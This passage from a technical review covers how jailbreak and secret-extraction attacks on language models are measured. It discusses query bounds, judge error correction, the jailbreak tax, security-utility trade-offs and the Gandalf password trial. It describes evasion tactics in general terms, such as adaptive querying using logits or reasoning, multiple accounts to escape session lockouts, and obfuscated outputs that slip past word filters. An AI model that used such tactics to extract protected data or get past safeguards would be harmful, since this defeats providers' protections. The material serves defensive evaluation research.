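A second bound in the paper is more useful for finding a secret. If the target has K equally likely values, and the replies are independent once the target is fixed, then

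N_min(ε) ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / I(Z;T)

With K = 1,024, one bit per reply and a very small ε, this gives about 9 questions, close to the ten that the halving strategy needs. The provider of the secret-word assistant can also use the formula to set a limit on leakage. If the provider draws the word from 1,000 equally likely candidates and allows 20 messages, keeping the leak below about 0.2 bits per reply guarantees that the attacker ends up with the wrong word at least half the time, though it is hard to know how much a reply leaks.

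### What the experiments measured

Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leak for seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks aimed to extract a system prompt, obtain harmful output, or recover text that the researchers had made a model unlearn. The researchers used GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only in the harmful-output tests. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with numerical token scores (logits), the answer with the model's written reasoning, or all three. The researchers capped each attack at 2,000 queries.

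When attackers saw only the answer, they needed about a thousand queries. Adding token scores reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. For attacks that used the replies to revise their queries, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. On a plot with logarithmic axes, an exact inverse relation has a slope of −1, and the averages for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For attacks that only paraphrased a starting request, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. Attacks that ignore the replies gain little from extra information in them, so a test with fixed prompts cannot show how risky it is to return token probabilities.

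The researchers also found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, or restricting sampling to the more probable tokens, reduced the leak and increased the number of queries needed. A provider that lets customers choose the temperature has less control over both.

These results are good evidence that feedback reduces the number of queries an attack needs, but the figures may not apply to other systems. The researchers estimated mutual information by training a small language model with methods that give lower bounds, so the true leak may be larger. A provider that underestimated the leak in the formula would overestimate the number of queries an attacker needs. The researchers also asked GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models to reason step by step, and this reasoning may reveal more or less than the built-in reasoning that some services hide.

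### What an API should return

A provider can compensate for giving users extra feedback by allowing fewer messages. In these experiments, token probabilities helped the attacker about as much as a tenfold increase in the message limit. Few users of a chat website would ever look at token probabilities, so the provider should withhold them and keep the message limit where it is.

Developers lose more because they use token probabilities to find answers that the model was unsure of and to rank alternatives. Visible reasoning lets a user find the step where a calculation went wrong. Explanations of refusals also help users. A nurse whose question about a dose is blocked would like to know what to change, but a fixed notice hides this from her as well as from attackers.

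A provider can reduce these losses by giving more detail only to customers whose identity it has checked. It then needs a separate threat model for each group, since an attacker with a verified account has different access from one with a free account. The provider can also use the same notice for every block, so nobody can tell whether the input filter, the model or the output filter stopped the request. Holding replies back until the checks finish, as DoubtProbe does, hides partial text but makes users wait for the slower of the model and the defence.

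### Three threat models from 2026

The table below lists what three papers state about their attackers. For the survey by Xu and colleagues, it covers only the black-box attacker.

| Paper | Access | Knowledge of the defence | Budget | Adaptivity | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DoubtProbe* | Any text prompt; sees only the final outcome | No view of the defence's internals or intermediate results | No limit stated | Objective covers one prompt; the paper also reports tests with adaptive attacks | Whether the attacker knows the defence exists or how it works; number of tries |
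| Reš and colleagues | Prompts only | Names three levels; tests only the defence-unaware attacker | No limit stated | Fixed attack prompts | What the attacker sees after each try; number of tries |
| Xu and colleagues | API inputs and replies, including refusals; surrogate models allowed; no prefilling or fine-tuning | Not stated | No cap; tokens and time measured afterwards | Revises prompts after replies | Whether token probabilities are visible; what the attacker knows of the defence; when they must stop |

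None of the three sets a limit on the attacker's inputs. Reš and colleagues do use the word "budget", but for the amount of punctuation their defence may insert. Xu and colleagues write that the attacker wants to minimise effort, which is a goal rather than a limit.

DoubtProbe's results show how much the missing limit on tries matters. On one jailbreak benchmark, the defence cut the attack success rate from 29.3% to 10.0%. If each try had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. If the defence always misses the same tenth of requests, 20 tries are no better than one. Without results for repeated tries, a reader can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

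What the papers omit about the attacker's knowledge is harder to quantify. Of the three papers, only the one by Reš and colleagues makes clear exactly which level of attacker its main results describe. Its threat model is therefore more informative than the others, even though the attacker it tests is weak.

### Machine-readable profiles

In October 2025, Hong and colleagues proposed that researchers publish such assumptions as explicit, machine-readable profiles. These would cover matters such as query limits and access to side channels, which are unintended sources of information such as the time a system takes to refuse. The attacker's part of a profile includes the goal, the level of access, the permitted queries, any helper models, whether the attack takes one turn or several, the need to avoid detection, and the budget in tokens, computation, time or money.

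A profile for the secret-word assistant might look like this:

```
access:
  system_prompt: hidden
  earlier_turns: cannot be edited
  prefilling: no
  temperature: fixed at 0.7
  token_probabilities: no
  visible_reasoning: no
  filter_notice: same text every time
knowledge:
  defence: knows a filter exists, not its rule
  surrogate_model: none
  secret: one of 1,000 words, drawn at random
budget:
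  inputs: 20
  tokens_per_input: 500
  accounts: 1
  time: 24 hours
adaptivity: revises inputs after each reply
```

A program can compare two such files and list every difference, which is hard to do with two paragraphs of prose. An empty field is also easier to notice than a missing sentence. For example, DoubtProbe's threat model doesn't specify the inputs, and a file like this would have had a blank field there.

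A later version of the paper by Hong and colleagues describes a testing platform that automates part of this work. For each test, it records the model, attack, defence, forbidden requests and judge, along with their settings. It also records the number of queries, calls to helper models, running time and date. The platform can test only single-turn attacks. Hong and colleagues also note that results from commercial APIs are measurements at a particular time.

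Hong and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean access to the model's internals, so their list of attacker dimensions has no separate entry for what the attacker knows about the defence. The three levels that Reš and colleagues define would fill this gap. Hong and colleagues also complain that public collections of jailbreak prompts rarely record the attacker's capabilities or costs. They released their own collection of 445,752 jailbreak entries, but its labels cover only whether a prompt is a jailbreak, where it came from and which tactic it uses.

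A complete profile can also be wrong. A provider can use its logs to confirm how many inputs a tester sent and from how many accounts, but not whether the tester had read about the filter before writing the first input.

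## Deciding when an output violates the policy

The provider of the secret-word assistant could check for policy violations with a program that searches every released reply for "river". The program is fast and consistent, but it misses a reply that spells the word backwards. It also flags a reply that mentions a river in passing and gives the attacker no reason to think that "river" is the secret. Under the true test, V, a reply violates the policy if it discloses the secret word. The program is only a judge, J, so a success rate measured with it depends on how closely J agrees with V.

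### The true test and the judge

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a probabilistic threat model for jailbreaking as

M = (s, 𝒟, 𝒞)

The success criterion s, which is the same as V, takes a response and the original request and returns 1 if the response is a violation and 0 if it isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues call it an oracle because it is right by definition and an evaluator can't normally consult it during a test. For a provider's policy, the nearest equivalent is a panel of experts who rule on each response. The goal distribution 𝒟 is the population of forbidden requests that the test is supposed to represent. The conditions 𝒞 cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

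In practice, an evaluator replaces s with a judge and 𝒟 with a finite list of test requests. Either replacement can bias the result, and a larger test doesn't remove the bias. For example, running the word-search program on ten thousand replies gives a precise estimate of how often "river" appears, which can differ from how often the replies violate the policy.

A criterion can also be exact but produce a success rate that has nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine one under which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that a simple program could apply without error. If a criterion is vague, for example because it doesn't specify whether a strong hint discloses the secret word, two careful people may label the same reply differently, and neither label is more accurate than the other.

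### Test requests that are really forbidden

The choice of goal distribution affects the true violation probability as well as the measured one. Suppose an attack works on 90% of forbidden requests about fraud and 10% of those about weapons. Its violation probability is 50% if the two topics are equally common, and 82% if nine requests in ten concern fraud. A provider therefore has to choose how to weight topics, for example by how often users ask about them or by how much harm they could cause.

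An answer to a permitted request is not a violation. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had written to compare 17 jailbreak methods, with ten requests for each of 16 categories taken from large providers' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the judged success rate ranged from 31% to 52% across models and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. One request in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading.

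They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. That version prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. An answer would clearly violate the policy for only one of the requests. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless.

Most of the ten requests were questions about whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, and lacked the detail needed to do it. Answering yes and requesting more information produces no campaign material. Some of the requests never mentioned politics and could have been about a marketing campaign. The only clear violation was a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it in the sample responses that Chu and colleagues provided.

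Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a breach of an explicit prohibition. One of the ten requests was a clear violation, so clearly forbidden requests can account for at most ten of those percentage points. This classification depends on how one reads the policy, which also prohibits "facilitating" political campaigns. A strict reader might count several borderline requests as forbidden.

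*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, shows how an evaluator can check requests in advance. It uses 360 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Half of them state a harmful purpose openly. The other half ask for technical content that would be harmful whatever the user's purpose. Two outside experts rated each request in this second half, considering whether it was scientifically sensible, how much harm an answer could do, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance.

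The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same knowledge has ordinary industrial uses. Timm and colleagues point out that every model refused almost all of the plain requests in these two areas. This is useful evidence that the requests violate the providers' policies, but a model can also refuse a request that its provider's policy allows.

Comparisons between topics are also difficult because nobody has calibrated the requests for severity. If a model fails more often on adult content than on hate speech, the adult-content requests may just have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison reasonable when both sets of requests come from real use of the system. The comparison then shows which kind of violation happens more often in practice, though not which safeguard is weaker.

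### How judge errors change a success rate

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs it flags. Let α be the probability that an output really violates the policy when the attacker gets one output per goal.

A judge can flag an output in two ways. With probability α the output is a violation, and the judge then catches it with probability TPR. With probability 1 − α the output is harmless, and the judge flags it anyway with probability FPR. The expected attack success rate is the sum of the two:

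E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true violation probability, α = 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each system, yet the expected success rate is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B.

These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for system A, and 0.90 and 0.30 for system B. Each system produces 50 violations in 100 outputs. For system A, the judge flags 38 of the violations and 8 of the harmless outputs, for a total of 46. For system B, it flags 45 violations and 15 harmless outputs, for a total of 60. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but most are misses on A and false alarms on B. A reader who saw only the resulting success rates, 46% and 60%, would conclude that A was safer, even though both systems violate the policy equally often.

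Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, which rarely happened with other models. They also scored one attack with two judges, which disagreed about which of two models it succeeded on more often. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

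Judges' errors can also differ between attacks. An attack that adds meaningless strings of characters to a request may confuse the model into writing nonsense, and some judges count nonsense as success. Such an attack could get a higher measured success rate than a better attack that produces readable answers.

If the judge has the same error rates on everything it scores, and flags a larger share of violations (TPR) than of harmless outputs (FPR), the measured violation rates rank systems correctly on average. The measured gaps between systems are smaller than the true gaps, because a difference in the true violation rate α is multiplied by TPR − FPR.

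The formula covers one output per goal. When an attacker gets many tries and the evaluator counts any flagged reply as a success, false positives become more likely with each try. A judge with a false positive rate of 2.3% would wrongly flag at least one of 20 harmless replies about 37% of the time, if its errors were independent.

### Correcting a measured rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α:

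α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test.

The correction is unstable when TPR and FPR are close. If a judge catches 60% of violations and flags 40% of harmless outputs, the denominator (TPR − FPR) is 0.2, so a three-point error in the measured rate becomes a 15-point error in the estimate. If TPR and FPR are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about violations and the formula divides by zero.

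Correcting the measured violation rate for a judge's errors becomes unreliable when violations are rare. If the measured rate is 3%, a false positive rate of 2% implies some real violations, while a false positive rate of 3% implies none. An evaluator would need to label many harmless outputs by hand to determine which false positive rate is correct.

Sometimes the result is less than 0 or greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. This may be due to chance variation in a small sample, or the judge may have different error rates on these outputs than on the sample used to check it. Rounding the result to 0 or 1 hides the problem.

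### FAR.AI's evaluator

Timm and colleagues built a judge that uses a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to give each response three scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how far the response complies with the request in usable detail. The second measures its relevance to the attacker's original goal. The third is the share of harmful elements from a prepared list that appear in the response. A response counts as a success only if it reaches 0.75 on each of the first two scores and 0.5 on the third.

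To check this evaluator, members of FAR.AI's own red team (its specialists in attacking AI systems) labelled 600 responses. Under their written instructions, a violation had to give specific guidance towards the harmful task and be relevant to the original goal. A response counted if it gave the forbidden content after an initial refusal, but not if it agreed to help and then gave none.

The evaluator and the first human labels disagreed on 84 responses. Reviewers relabelled these responses without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 of the human labels. In the final count, the evaluator wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless responses, a false positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of 246 real jailbreaks, a false negative rate of 23.6%. The second review could raise but not lower the evaluator's apparent accuracy, because reviewers rechecked only the responses where the evaluator and the first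 labels disagreed.

A false negative rate of 23.6% means a TPR of 0.764. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, as measured by the evaluator. The corrected rate at that threshold is

(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 0.98

If the overall error rates held for every attack and model, an attack would need to work on about 98% of requests to have an expected score of 75%. But the error rates vary by domain, and so does the corrected rate.

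| Domain | False positive rate | False negative rate | True rate implied by a measured 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.0% | 11.4% | 85% |
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% | 92% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% | 97% |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% | Above 100% |
| Biological | 0.0% | 33.3% | Above 100% |

In biology, an attack that worked on every request would have an expected score of 67%. If the evaluator's misses were independent, the attack would reach the 75% threshold on the 72 final-stage requests about 8% of the time. The expert-guided search still found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so the evaluator probably missed fewer successes on those attacks. The search found none for the newer Grok 4.5, but this is weaker evidence of good safeguards than the same result would be in the cyber domain, where the evaluator misses a much smaller share of successes.

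The rates are also uncertain because the samples are small. The biological miss rate comes from 60 real jailbreaks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 22.7% to 45.9%. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the final labels included no real jailbreaks, so the evaluator's miss rate for those models is unknown. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't affect comparisons between models. Their evidence on misses comes from two models with similar miss rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%).

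The way the 600 responses were chosen may also make the evaluator's miss rate look too low. For those two models, the sample was balanced between responses the evaluator had flagged and responses it hadn't. The final figures imply that 188 of the 194 flagged responses were real jailbreaks, as were 58 of the 206 unflagged ones, so the evaluator missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in the sample. If unflagged responses are much more common in the full test, the miss rate there would be higher. With 100 flagged and 900 unflagged responses and the same proportions, there would be about 97 real jailbreaks in the first group and 253 in the second, and the evaluator would miss 72% of the total.

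The 98% figure therefore suggests that the evaluator undercounts successes. To support a firm claim about a single attack, a person could read all 72 responses in the domain. To support a claim about many attacks, the evaluator should label a random sample of responses from each system and type of attack.

### Whether a violation has to be useful

A response can be detailed and relevant but still wrong. FAR.AI told its labellers that technical answers had to be specific enough for an expert to check, but no expert checked them. Researchers disagree about whether a wrong answer should count as a successful jailbreak.

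Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when an attack gets past its safeguards. They avoided the problem of grading dangerous answers by making models refuse harmless questions, mostly in mathematics and biology, that have known answers. They then used eight attacks to get answers anyway. If BaseUtil is the model's accuracy without the refusals, and JailUtil its accuracy on the questions where the attack got an answer, the jailbreak tax is

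JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

The tax, meaning the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, was as high as 92%. One model normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the worst attack reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, so the refusals themselves had not damaged the model. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax, and the tax was no smaller for larger models.

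Success rates alone can therefore put attacks in the wrong order for someone who needs correct answers. Suppose a model normally answers 94% of questions correctly. An attack that gets an answer 99% of the time with a 90% tax produces correct answers to about 9% of the questions, while one that gets an answer only 20% of the time with no tax produces correct answers to about 19%.

More recent evidence suggests that defenders shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make models less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with its maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Many of the attacks disguised the question, and weaker models often failed to decode it. The attack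 that was best at evading Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers not rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. This conclusion is inconvenient for a company that wants to show its models are safe. But they tested one family of models, used harmless questions, and included many attacks that current filters would stop. None of their attacks needed a language model to rewrite each request, the method with the highest tax in the earlier study. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average.

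Timm and colleagues cite this research for the claim that the tax disappears as models become more capable, but it shows only a large reduction on short questions. They have a better argument for leaving accuracy out, because their test already omits whole classes of stronger attack. A model that gives a flawed answer to a simple attack may give a better one to an attack they didn't try.

Whether V should require a correct answer depends on what the policy is meant to prevent. For the secret word, V should require correctness, because a wrong guess discloses nothing. For harassment, it shouldn't, because an abusive message does harm whether or not its claims are true. For dangerous technical advice, the policy usually forbids the attempt to help, but the provider cares most about help that works. An evaluator should then report the rate of violations and the accuracy of the answers separately,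 because a model that seldom complies and one that complies often but badly can get the same combined score.

### Defining a violation and enforcing the definition

Filters and other defences also need a definition of a violation. Kim and colleagues divide a defence into two tasks, defining which outputs are unsafe and enforcing that definition. If D* is the true set of unsafe outputs and D̂ is the set the defence is designed to prevent, an attacker can succeed in two ways. They can find an output in D* that lies outside D̂, such as the secret word spelled backwards when the filter looks only for the exact word. Or they can get past the enforcement and obtain an output inside D̂.

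The "purple" experiment ruled out the first kind of failure by making D̂ and D* identical. Training only made strings that broke the rule harder to find. Against one model, the search needed a 20-token string and 100 steps before any training, at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps after the first round, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after a second round of training against such strings. An output filter that blocks every reply containing the word enforces the same definition perfectly.

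Policies on real harms have no such exact definition, so a perfect filter for D̂ can still let violations through. Kim and colleagues found that output filtering essentially solved existing jailbreak benchmarks, in some cases reducing toxic output by more than 90%. They took this as a criticism of the benchmarks, which mostly test how well a defence enforces a given definition, and whose own definitions are severely flawed. A developer who keeps improving a defence against such a benchmark may end up enforcing only the benchmark's definition.

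The problem is most severe when the judge and the filter use the same definition. Suppose the provider of the secret-word assistant blocks every reply that contains "river" and then uses the same word search to judge the replies it released. The measured success rate will be zero for any attacker, even one who got the word spelled backwards in every session. The judge may have caught most disclosures before the provider added the filter, but its TPR on the disclosures that get past the filter is zero.

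The correction formula can't fix this, because a judge that never flags anything has a TPR and an FPR of zero. An evaluator who used the TPR measured before the filter was added would get a corrected rate of zero, with no warning that it was wrong. The judge's error rates must be measured on outputs that the complete system has released, labelled by people who apply the policy rather than the filter's rule.

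## The defender's objective: fewer violations without losing ordinary users

An assistant that refuses every message never reveals its secret word, but it is useless to everyone. Pfister and colleagues treat blocking every input as the extreme case, with perfect security and no utility. The objective must therefore state how much usefulness to ordinary users the provider will give up for fewer violations.

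### A floor on utility or a weighted sum

One standard form of the objective sets a minimum level of benign utility. Let S_d be the deployed system with defence d, w(S_d) its worst-case violation probability over the stated class of attackers, and U(S_d) its benign utility. The provider solves

minimise w(S_d) subject to U(S_d) ≥ u_min

The provider first sets a minimum level of usefulness, for example that 98% of ordinary sessions run without a wrongful block. It then picks the defence with the fewest violations among those that meet this minimum. If a single violation could do severe harm, the provider can instead cap the probability of a violation and maximise usefulness within that cap.

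The other standard form adds security and utility together with weights. Pfister and colleagues use it in D-SEC, the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. D-SEC has three actors: a developer who builds an application and adds a defence, attackers who try to exploit the application, and users who want ordinary help from it. Attackers and users have separate distributions of sessions, and both distributions depend on the defence. The developer maximises

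V^λ(d) = (1 − λ) Q(d) + λ R(d)

where Q(d) is the security of defence d, R(d) is its utility to users, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. (V^λ is a score for the whole defence and has nothing to do with the violation test V.) At λ = 0 only security counts, and the best defence blocks everything. At λ = 1 only users count, and the best defence blocks nothing.

Pfister and colleagues suggest a measure for each term. The Attacker Failure Rate (AFR) is the share of attacker sessions in which every attack fails. The Session Completion Rate (SCR) is the share of user sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. If B = 1 marks a blocked session, and the superscripts A and U stand for attackers and users, then

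AFR = P(B^A = 1), SCR = P(B^U = 0)

AFR is one minus the violation probability averaged over the population of attackers, so it doesn't describe the worst case.

A third measure, Attacks per Exploit (APE), is the average number of attacks that a successful attacker sends:

APE = E[N^A | B^A = 0]

Here N^A is the number of attacks in the session, which may be smaller than the attacker's budget N. APE excludes attackers who fail, so if a defence stops all but a few who succeed immediately, its APE is close to 1, the same as with no defence.

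### When the two forms disagree

Suppose a provider has three candidate defences.

| Defence | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Lenient | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With a floor of 0.85 on utility, the provider can't use the strict defence, and it prefers the moderate one to the lenient one because 0.86 is more than 0.80. But the moderate defence never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weight λ. The strict defence scores 0.95 − 0.15λ, the moderate one 0.86 + 0.02λ, and the lenient one 0.80 + 0.18λ. The strict and lenient defences tie at λ ≈ 0.45, where both score 0.88 and the moderate defence scores 0.87. Below that value the strict defence scores highest, and above it the lenient one does.

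On a graph of security against utility, the moderate defence lies below the straight line joining the other two, so no weighted sum of security and utility would select it, whatever the weights. The provider could reach the line by giving five accounts in nine the strict defence and the rest the lenient one. On average, this matches the moderate defence's utility of 0.88 and has slightly better security, 0.883. But an attacker with several accounts would soon find one with the lenient defence, and most users would have a utility of 0.80, below the floor.

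A floor suits a provider that knows what its customers will tolerate but can't say how many spoiled user sessions it would accept to prevent one violation. The weighted sum requires that exchange rate but expresses it only indirectly, through λ. Suppose the service has a million user sessions and 100 attacker sessions a day, and moving from the lenient to the strict defence stops 15 more attackers but spoils 180,000 more user sessions. A provider with λ = 0.45 is almost indifferent between the two defences, so it implicitly accepts about 12,000 spoiled sessions to stop one attacker. With 10,000 attacker sessions a day, the same λ would imply accepting only about 120. It is better to choose the exchange rate first and derive λ from it.

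### Ending a session after repeated flags

A filter that blocks individual messages lets the attacker try again. The provider can also count the flagged messages in a session and end the session at the T-th. Pfister and colleagues call this an adaptive defence because it takes earlier messages into account.

Suppose the filter flags each attack with probability 0.80, and each attack succeeds with probability 0.05. In the remaining 15% of cases the filter misses the message but the model gives nothing away. An attacker with plenty of messages can ignore those cases and only needs one success before the T-th flag. Of the messages that lead to a flag or a success, 0.05/0.85 = 1/17 succeed, so the attacker's chance is

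1 − (16/17)^T

Ordinary users trigger the filter too, with probability 0.01 per prompt. The system locks out a user who sends 20 prompts if at least T of them trigger it, which has probability

1 − Σ_{k=0}^{T−1} C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k)

The table compares three thresholds with a system that never ends a session. In that system, the attacker's only limit is 20 messages per account.

| Rule | Attacker succeeds, one account | Attacker succeeds, ten accounts | Users locked out |
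|---|---|---|---|
| Never end the session | 64% | Over 99.9% | None |
| End it at the third flag | 17% | 84% | 0.1% |
| End it at the second flag | 11% | 70% | 1.7% |
| End it at the first flag | 6% | 45% | 18% |

The three-flag rule removes most of the risk from a single account and locks out about one user in a thousand. Lowering the threshold to one flag stops another 11% of attackers but locks out nearly a fifth of users. A defender who requires at least 99% session completion would choose the three-flag rule, while one who uses a weighted sum would choose the two-flag rule for any λ between about 0.25 and 0.77.

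An attacker with ten accounts can undo most of the rule's benefit, so its effectiveness depends on how well the provider can link accounts that belong to one person. An evaluator would reach opposite conclusions about the same defence depending on whether the threat model allows one account or ten.

The lockout figures also assume that all users are alike. Someone who sends 100 prompts in a session has an 8% chance of reaching three flags, even if each prompt is as harmless as everyone else's. A geography teacher who keeps asking about rivers might trigger the filter with a fifth of her prompts, and the three-flag rule would then lock her out of a 20-prompt session 79% of the time. Under all three rules, 18% of users have at least one reply blocked. Pfister and colleagues count only locked sessions when they calculate SCR for session blocking, so their measure leaves out this loss.

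### The Gandalf experiment

Pfister and colleagues tested their threat model with Gandalf, the password game that the secret-word assistant is based on. A player passes a level by entering the password, so the researchers know which attackers succeeded without relying on a judge.

In a randomised trial in October and November 2024, they assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4. They also assigned each player to a general chatbot, a summariser, or a chatbot that discusses only wizards. Players first faced a model with no defence, then one with a short instruction to protect the password. Three stronger defences followed in random order:

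- a word filter, which in the general chatbot blocked replies containing the password and messages containing "password" or "secret";
- a checker, which was a second call to the same model to judge the exchange;
- a long system prompt with detailed rules and examples.

The last level combined all three. The researchers collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 players.

To measure utility, the researchers tested the general chatbot under every defence with 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public dataset and 60 harmless but borderline prompts. They wrote the borderline prompts to trigger the defences, for example by asking the chatbot to spell a treasure-hunt clue backwards. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each defence refused.

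| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, ordinary | GPT-4o-mini, borderline | GPT-4, ordinary | GPT-4, borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Word filter | 2.4% | 23.7% | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Checker | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long system prompt | 0.1% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| All combined | 2.2% | 32.2% | 1.9% | 26.3% |

With GPT-4, the combined defence has an SCR of 0.98 on ordinary prompts and 0.74 on borderline ones. A provider that requires an SCR of at least 0.85 would accept the defence if it tested on ordinary prompts and reject it if it tested on borderline ones. The borderline set is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 26.3% is wide, from 15.5% to 39.7%. Neither set represents a particular service. An IT help desk, where people often ask about passwords, probably resembles the borderline set more than a homework assistant does.

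Counting refusals can miss a loss of utility. With GPT-4 as a general chatbot, the long system prompt defeated 93% of attackers and refused only 0.2% of ordinary prompts. But the median reply was about 15% shorter than without a defence, compared with 2% shorter under the short instruction, and the content of the replies also changed. Length is a crude measure of utility, since some users prefer short answers, but it shows that this defence affected users it never blocked.

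The 93% may slightly overstate the defence's effectiveness. For the first three weeks of the trial, a bug placed a second, wrong password in this system prompt, so the model could have revealed that one and kept the real password secret. Pfister and colleagues believe the effect was small but did not investigate it.

The combined defence seems weaker than the long system prompt it includes. With GPT-4 as a general chatbot, 78% of attackers failed against it. This is probably because players reached the last level, which used the combined defence, only after beating each of its three defences separately, so it faced better attackers. Ranking the two defences by attacker failure rate (AFR) would therefore compare two different populations of players.

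APE can mislead in a different way. Against the summariser with GPT-4o-mini, successful players needed an average of 1.3 attacks with no defence, 2.0 with the combined defence and 46.6 with the long system prompt. The combined defence was only slightly better than no defence by this measure, even though 83% of the attackers who faced it failed.

### Combining defences and counting flags in Gandalf

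The researchers compared the defences on the same attacks by sending all three the last prompt from each session at the three middle levels. They left out the summariser, where refusals are hard to detect, and prompts that the short instruction alone could stop. Only 14.5% of the attacks were caught by all three defences. Each defence also caught some that the other two missed, which is a good reason to combine them.

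The best way to combine the three defences depends on λ. Blocking a message when any defence flags it gave a security of 0.87 and a utility of 0.62 on the borderline prompts. Blocking only when all three flag it gave 0.15 and 0.99. Three yes-or-no verdicts allow 256 possible rules, and the researchers searched them all. At λ = 0.5 the best rule scored 0.79, compared with 0.75 for blocking on any flag and 0.57 for requiring all three. This gain is modest, and some of it may be luck, because the search measured utility on 60 hand-written prompts.

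Session blocking produced a larger improvement. The researchers took successful sessions whose final prompt had passed all three defences and counted how many earlier prompts in each session the defences would have flagged. Ending the session at the third flag from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because most players tried several detectable prompts before finding an undetectable one. At λ = 0.4, with borderline users, the best threshold was two flags.

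The 75% comes from replaying old sessions in which players faced no limit on flags, so they had no reason to be careful. Players who knew about the limit might have practised elsewhere or opened a new session after the second flag. The user sessions were also artificial. Pfister and colleagues gave them the same lengths as attacker sessions and assumed that flags were independent. The independence assumption understates the risk to someone whose work keeps touching on a sensitive subject.

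The experiment covers only password extraction, where success is easy to define and the password has no legitimate use for the player. Gandalf has no cases like a chemistry request that may be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks. The three models are also well behind those that providers offer in 2026. A later check with GPT-4o reused prompts that players had written for the other models, so it did not test how players would have adapted. AFR also counts players who lost interest as failed attackers, so it partly measures patience.

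Pfister and colleagues work for Lakera, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that applications need layered defences, but they released their data and code. They also warn against using the results to rank types of defence, because they put more work into the long system prompt than into the checker.

### False-alarm budgets and real traffic

Many filters score each prompt and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. To maintain a minimum level of utility for ordinary users, the provider can choose the threshold to meet a false-alarm budget, the largest share of harmless prompts that the filter may flag. For a budget of 5%, the provider scores a set of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that only the top 5% exceed it.

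In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a budget holds for real users. They studied four detectors that look for signs of an attack in a model's activations or gradients, and a simpler filter that measures how unusual the text is. They ran all five on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attacker only reused published jailbreaks and did not adapt to the detector.

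A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model, when its thresholds were set using 200 curated prompts and a false-positive limit of 5%. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded that limit. Curated prompts tend to be tidier than what people type into a chatbot, and MTK gave them lower scores.

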